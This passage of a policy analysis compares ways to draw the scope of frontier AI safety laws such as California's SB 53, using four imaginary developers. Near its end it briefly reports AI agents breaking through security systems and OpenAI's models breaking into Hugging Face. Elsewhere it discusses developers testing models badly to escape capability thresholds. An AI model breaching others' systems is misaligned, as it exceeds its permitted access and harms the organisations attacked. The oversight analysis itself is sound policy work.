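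There is no evidence that any developer has kept its training compute below a threshold to avoid the rules. Outside estimates put DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 at between 42% and 58% of the European threshold, too far below it to suggest that their developers were trying to stay just under it. Inkling's main training run apparently ended slightly above that threshold, and a company trying to avoid the rules would be unlikely to stop there. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below the American threshold, but it disclosed this itself and wants the threshold lowered.

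Present data are too imprecise to test for avoidance by checking whether unusually many models fall just under a compute threshold. Outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would hide a cluster of models at 95% of the threshold. Only the companies' own figures, which they usually keep secret, could reveal it.

### Exemption as reassurance

Exemption could also mislead people into thinking the state has judged a developer safe. SB 53's findings, which include a warning about smaller companies, do not support that conclusion. No developer is known to have advertised its exemption as a sign of safety, and no survey shows that customers or investors see it as one.

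Legal thresholds seem to influence which models companies examine. Microsoft now runs its first round of screening on any model that falls under the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York. According to its change log, it aligned the framework's scope with the regulations. It also screens models that it has substantially fine-tuned. If it doesn't know how much compute went into another company's original model, it uses a third of 10^25 operations as the cut-off, the figure in the European Commission's guidelines. Under these rules, Microsoft wouldn't automatically screen a new model of its own trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, however capable it was.

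This may be for administrative convenience rather than out of misplaced trust in the thresholds, but the model is left out either way. Microsoft limits the problem by using the lower European threshold, but a company that sold only in America and copied California's could leave out far more capable models.

### Customers and investors

An exempt developer might publish a framework because its investors or customers insist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that investors could use assessments of frameworks to judge their exposure to AI risks, and that companies building on a model could use them to see what liabilities they might inherit. Both groups therefore have a reason to ask for a framework, but there is no public evidence that anyone has made one a condition of a contract or an investment.

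Recent investments suggest that investors don't generally require a published framework. SSI, Thinking Machines and Reflection have together raised more than $14 billion without publishing one. Nvidia has its own framework but still invested in SSI. It may have asked SSI for safety commitments that neither company has disclosed. Such commitments would give Nvidia some protection but leave the public uninformed.

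## Proposals to redraw the line

Some reformers want to lower the existing compute and revenue thresholds, and others want to measure something else, such as a company's spending or a model's capabilities. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's policy for years.

Four imaginary developers make the proposals easier to compare. Each is an independent company that operates in California, earns all its revenue from AI, and spends most of its research money on computing.

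| | Leader | Newcomer | Follower | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of its largest model ever | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Revenue last year | $20 billion | None | $1 billion | $20 million |
| AI research spending last year | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | $600 million | $60 million |
| Quality of the model | Among the best | Among the best, unreleased | About six months behind | Far behind |
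| Expert-level help with a serious cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

SB 53 doesn't require any of the four developers to publish a framework. Newcomer has crossed the compute threshold but has no revenue, so only the lighter duties apply to it. The other three have never trained a model above 10^26 operations. Leader is the most surprising case, but Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models shows that a company can reach the frontier with that little compute.

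### Keeping the line narrow

Soon after Newsom signed SB 53, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defended the law's present scope in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It argued that a law limited to a few large developers leaves everyone else free to experiment. It also argued that reports from those developers show the state which risks are real, and that legislators can write stricter rules once they have that evidence.

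This is a sensible way for the state to learn about the companies that file reports, but it would learn very little about the others. A developer below the compute threshold files nothing, so its safety problems won't appear in the evidence legislators are supposed to use when deciding whether to widen the law. Legislators would have to learn about Follower from journalists, government testers or an accident.

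The foundation accepts that the number will need updating because, it says, algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after about 53 months. The sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated would produce the same drop in 15 months. A legislature that revisits the number every few years might keep up with the slower rate but not the faster one.

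The foundation is also concerned that states will adopt conflicting definitions, and it recommends that they all follow the same national and international standards. New York and Illinois have since copied California's definitions, which removes much of the immediate problem but makes change harder, because a state that updates its threshold alone will break the uniformity that companies value.

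### Lowering the compute line to 10^25

The simplest reform would replace 10^26 with 10^25 in the state laws and leave the revenue test alone. Leader would then have to publish a framework. Start-up would become a frontier developer with the lighter duties, and Newcomer's position wouldn't change.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a more elaborate version in June, in a policy document written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

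- It develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The second condition fixes several problems with the revenue test in SB 53. Newcomer would have to publish a framework because of its research budget, even though it has never had a customer. A university hospital's patient fees wouldn't count, because only AI revenue would count. The $500 million threshold would also rise with inflation.

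Reflection AI might qualify. FutureSearch estimates that the company spends about $150 million a month, or $1.8 billion a year, so it would meet the size condition if at least 56% of that goes to AI research. Its Beam model took roughly 10^25 operations to train, which is too close to the compute threshold to tell whether the model crosses it. SSI could qualify without releasing anything, but a regulator would need to see its accounts and training records to know whether it does.

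Anthropic's proposal also covers smaller models made by large companies. Under SB 53, a developer's framework has to address only its models above the compute threshold. Anthropic would require covered developers to publish a risk report every six months on all the models they offer to outsiders and any substantially riskier models they use internally. A company that qualified because of one large model would also have to report on its small, efficient ones.

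The proposal's weak point is its compute condition. It would exclude Follower, whose model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, however much the company earned. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took fewer than 6 × 10^24. Anthropic anticipates this problem and writes that, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls, "it may make sense to introduce a threshold based on capabilities". It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

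The proposal has no lighter tier either. A developer with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, $40 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would have no duties under it, whereas SB 53 requires that developer to report critical safety incidents. The developer would lose its state duties if Congress replaced the state laws with a federal law built on Anthropic's criteria.

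### Anthropic's draft bill and its critics

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Two sides criticized the draft, but only one was mainly concerned with its scope.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the bill's compute line of 10^25. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to the outlet's own summary, the bill would even reach start-ups far below that scale, but a compute line can't do that. The stronger form of the objection is that ordinary start-ups will cross the line as computing gets cheaper.

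Whether Sacks is right depends on whether the October draft kept the size condition from Anthropic's June proposal, which is unclear. With that condition, the law would apply to a start-up only if it had $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget. Nearly all Silicon Valley companies would remain exempt, even if computing became cheaper.

Without the condition, the prediction is plausible. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $18 million at the prices used earlier, which many venture-backed companies can already afford. If computing became 30% cheaper every year, the same run would cost about $3 million after five years. A company like Start-up, whose model poses no danger, would then face the same rules as Google.

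Raising the compute threshold back to 10^26 wouldn't achieve Sacks's goal of limiting the bill to true frontier companies, because it would leave out Leader. A condition based on company size would protect start-ups much better than a higher compute threshold.

Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's bill as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills call for outside evaluators, but Anthropic's has no licensing or standards for them. Under Anthropic's bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety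 bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would have to be imminent and as severe as the catastrophes that SB 53 defines.

Hashim points out that both bills would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so any federal definition would replace the states' definitions. Hashim also calls Anthropic's draft "remarkably rigid", because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. If Congress fixed the compute threshold just as rigidly, a mistake in the number would apply nationwide, and no state could correct it.

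Anthropic responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. A revised bill could also change the scope, so it may no longer contain the clause at issue in the dispute with Sacks.

### Testing the company's research

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should target companies instead of models. It could cover companies based on how much they spend on AI research or how much computing power they use in total.

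Ball had already criticised tests based on a single model. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball writes that start-ups, academics and Chinese developers work hard to use compute efficiently because they have little of it, while the largest companies have a reason to use less if that spares them regulatory scrutiny. The efficient methods then spread, often through free research papers.

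A threshold on a developer's total compute is harder to avoid by training smaller models. Suppose a developer trains ten models in a year with 5 × 10^25 operations each. None is a frontier model under SB 53, but together they use 5 × 10^26 operations, so a company-wide threshold of 10^26 would cover the developer. The total could also include experiments and the compute models use while reasoning, which SB 53's definition either leaves out or doesn't clearly count.

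A company test also suits duties that aren't about a finished model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that includes embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people. The evaluators would watch everything the company does, and a speed limit would apply to its whole research programme, so it would be odd for either duty to depend on the size of one training run.

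Spending is also fairly easy to check, because companies already keep accounts and a regulator can audit a research budget without learning how a model works. But the law would have to define AI research. A car maker could spend $1 billion a year on self-driving software without training a general-purpose model, and a bank could do the same with fraud detection. The law could exclude both by covering only companies that also develop general-purpose models.

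Developers that imitate cheaply are harder to cover because they need little research. A spending threshold of $1 billion a year would cover Leader and Newcomer but miss Follower, which spends $600 million. A lower threshold could include it. According to the Reason Foundation, Michigan's House Bill 4668 would have no compute threshold and would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Follower, whose training run cost about $15 million, would meet both tests, but Start-up would not be covered because it spent only $60 million in total.

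The Michigan test works surprisingly well for these four companies, but it would become less effective over time. A company that distils other developers' models might need to spend much less than $100 million a year, and falling chip prices will keep reducing the cost of a given training run. Inflation raises costs, but too slowly to offset this.

### Testing what the model can do

The best-known argument for regulating models by their risks comes from Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, which warned about small but dangerous models. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, Newsom asked whether the law should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", meaning cost and compute. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether a model's risks change at any particular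 amount of compute.

A law that took Newsom's question literally would apply to any model that passed certain tests of dangerous ability. It would cover Leader, Newcomer and Follower and leave out Start-up, which is exactly the right result if the tests work. Writing such a law would take several steps:

1. Legislators or a regulator would choose the dangers. Anthropic's June proposal names biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
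2. Evaluators would choose tasks for each danger, keeping them private so that developers couldn't train for them.
3. They would test the model with its safeguards switched off, since a refusal says nothing about what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards.
4. The regulator would fix a score at which the law applies.
5. Evaluators would repeat the tests after significant further training, because a model's abilities can change.

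Step 4 is difficult because the results depend partly on luck. Suppose the law applied to any model that completed a simulated attack at least once in ten attempts. The chance of that is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^10

where *p* is the model's true rate of success on each attempt. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would come under the law in 65% of such tests, and escape in the other 35%. Kimi K3's one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 44%. More attempts would narrow the range, but a 32-step attack on a simulated network is expensive to run hundreds of times.

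Developers would also have a reason to test badly, because a low score would exempt them. They could give the model poor tools, too little time or unhelpful instructions. Independent evaluators would reduce this problem, but they need access to unreleased models, and an exempt developer has no duty to give it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not yet observed in existing ones. Tests designed around known dangers can easily miss these abilities.

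The most serious objection is timing. If the duty to write a framework starts only when a model fails a test, the framework comes too late to guide the testing. Newcomer could also run its unreleased model internally for months before anyone discovered that it should have had a framework.

A law could avoid this by basing the requirement on a developer's earlier models. Once one of them had passed a capability threshold, the developer would need a framework for every later model, starting on the first day of training. Leader and Follower would both be covered in time for their next models. A new company could still train its first dangerous model without a framework.

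Transformer defends compute thresholds as "the best tool we have to reduce the burden of AI regulation". Under a pure capability test, every developer would have to pay for an evaluation to find out whether it was exempt. With a compute threshold, most developers can tell at no cost that the law doesn't apply to them. This is a good argument for using compute to decide who must run evaluations, but it doesn't justify exempting a model that has already been evaluated and found dangerous.

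Most of the institutions needed for a capability test are also missing. OpenAI proposed federal rules in June 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal described how those rules would override state laws in far more detail than it described the threshold definitions, the measurement methods or the bodies that would assess the models. The rest of the proposal depended on those missing details. The same criticism applies to any capability test that leaves the choice of tasks and passing scores until later.

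### Letting the line move with the largest models

A relative threshold would cover every model trained with at least a set fraction, such as a tenth, of the compute used in the largest training run so far. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a one-tenth threshold would be 5 × 10^25. It would cover Leader and Newcomer but not Follower or Start-up.

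The main advantage of a threshold tied to the largest training run is that the number of models to supervise would stay steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would capture about 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold would grow faster every year. A small regulator could plan for about 15 models a year, and the start-ups Sacks is concerned about would probably stay below the threshold, since it would rise as computing got cheaper.

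But the line would move in the wrong direction for efficient models. Suppose a rival of Leader's trains a model with 7 × 10^26 operations. The line rises to 7 × 10^25, and Leader, at 6 × 10^25, no longer has any duties, although its model is as capable and as dangerous as before. This could happen even if the rival's model were worse than Leader's, and a single such training run could release several competitors from the law.

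A developer also couldn't tell whether a threshold tied to the largest training run covered it, because that run may belong to a competitor that keeps the compute figure secret. The government would have to collect compute totals from every developer and announce the threshold in advance, perhaps every January. Developers would then know the threshold for the year, but the regulator would have to rely on figures that few outsiders can check.

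Measuring distance from the frontier by capability instead of compute would account for efficient models. The law could cover any developer whose best model was within six months of the frontier, which would include Leader and Newcomer and probably Follower. This test is close to the EU's standard of matching "the most advanced models" and, like that standard, would stop covering older models that are still dangerous.

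### Letting a regulator decide

Legislators could let a regulator designate particular developers or models that the numerical tests miss. The EU has given the European Commission this power, so American legislators would have a precedent. Designation can be limited to a single company, whereas SB 53, as the California State Assembly described it in July 2025, would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" for everyone. Lawmakers later dropped that provision from the bill.

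The power would be useful for Follower because a regulator could act on published test results without proving how much compute the company used or whether it copied another model. The regulator could also leave Start-up alone without finding a threshold that separates the two companies. Newcomer would be harder to designate because the regulator would first have to know about its unreleased model.

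Critics worry that an official who could designate any developer at will could punish a company for its politics or spare a friendly one. Hashim describes Anthropic as a target of "a capricious executive branch" and explains the weakness of the company's October draft as an attempt to protect itself.

Anthropic's June proposal contains safeguards against such abuse, but they apply to the power to block models, not the power to decide which developers are covered. An agency would have to treat models of equivalent capability alike, and a developer could quickly challenge a decision in court. The same rules would suit decisions to designate a developer. A statute could also require published test results and written reasons, and have each designation expire unless the regulator renewed it. These conditions would slow the regulator down, but a few weeks' delay is usually acceptable when the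 developer would have to write a framework rather than shut down a model.

### Listing companies by name

The most direct way to redraw the line is to name the companies the rules cover. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence in effect does this, through voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Amodei says the steps recommended in the accord are similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

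When an agreement lists companies by name, no company has to calculate whether it is covered. Anthropic's commitments don't depend on how many of its models took more than 10^26 operations to train, nor do SpaceX's depend on an outside estimate of Grok 4's training compute. For a short agreement between a government and a few well-known companies, a list is probably better than any formula.

A list includes only the companies that its compilers think of or that agree to join. The six companies listed do not include SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection or the Chinese followers. Microsoft and Amazon are also missing, although both have published frameworks. The list has to be updated as companies grow or decline, and a voluntary signatory can leave when its commitments become expensive.

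A law listing the companies that must write safety frameworks would face legal challenges in the United States, where the Constitution forbids legislatures from punishing named parties without a trial. It might survive, because courts have upheld laws that name a company for reasons other than punishment. Legislators could avoid the question by writing general criteria and asking a regulator to publish the names of the companies that meet them. New York will do part of this when its new office publishes the list of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements.

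### California's recommendations for all developers

In September 2026, Governor Newsom commissioned new recommendations through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke through security systems. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report with advice from four experts in technology and governance, and Newsom released it on 18 November.

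The Governor of California announced recommendations that include "baseline standards for all AI developers", which the state would set instead of the companies. They also include independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Johnson (2026) explains in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the state could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

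Taken literally, "all AI developers" removes both thresholds. It would include all four imaginary companies, university laboratories, and a two-person firm that fine-tunes a chatbot for dentists. That reading follows the logic of Newsom's 2024 veto much more closely than SB 53 does. But the same announcement also refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", so the heavier duties may be meant for a smaller group. Legislators would then have to define "powerful" using a new threshold or one of the old ones.

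A baseline for all developers makes sense if it is simple enough. A rule against releasing models that give usable instructions for a biological weapon would place almost no burden on a start-up whose model can't give them. A duty to hire independent testers at every stage would be harder to justify. Epoch AI counts at least 324 models above 10^23 operations, and testing all of them would take evaluators away from the few most likely to be dangerous.

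California doesn't yet have enough approved evaluators even for the leading companies. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, creates a voluntary system of approved auditors, and the state has until 1 May 2027 to set the criteria for approving them (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A separate law starts a registry for AI auditors in 2029. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

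The recommendations need new legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on it after taking office in January. A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency clause could bring that date forward but needs a two-thirds vote. A federal law like either of the two bills in Congress could override the state law before 2028.

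California's Department of Technology is due to complete its first yearly review of SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. In that review, it could suggest a lower compute threshold or a spending test without waiting for legislators to agree on shutdown powers and audits. This change would be smaller than the governor's plan but could pass sooner.

OpenAI asked for a different kind of change in August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants SB 53 to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would fill a gap, because the law's current list of critical incidents leaves out most break-ins that injure nobody.

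OpenAI's amendment would change when the law applies to a model and which incidents count, but not the definition of a frontier model. Leader could have the same accident with a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and still not have to report it. The amendment would therefore work much better if combined with a lower compute threshold.

### Four developers under each proposal

Except where noted, the table assumes each proposal decides who must publish a safety framework. "Yes" means the developer must publish one. For the moving line, the largest run so far took 5 × 10^26 operations.

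| Proposal | Leader | Newcomer | Follower | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep SB 53's present tests | No | Lighter duties only | No | No |
| Lower the compute line to 10^25, keep the revenue test | Yes | Lighter duties only | No | Lighter duties only |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Compute line at 10^25 with no size condition | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | Yes | Yes | No | No |
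| Spending test in Michigan's HB 4668 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capability test | Yes | Yes, once somebody tests the model | Yes | No |
| Line at a tenth of the largest run | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Designation by a regulator | Likely | Only if the regulator knows about the model | Possible | Unlikely |
| List of names, as in the White House accord | Only if listed | Probably not | Probably not | No |
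| OpenAI's August 2026 request | No | No framework, but perhaps monitoring during training | No | No |
| California's November 2026 recommendations, read literally | Baseline standards | Baseline standards | Baseline standards | Baseline standards |
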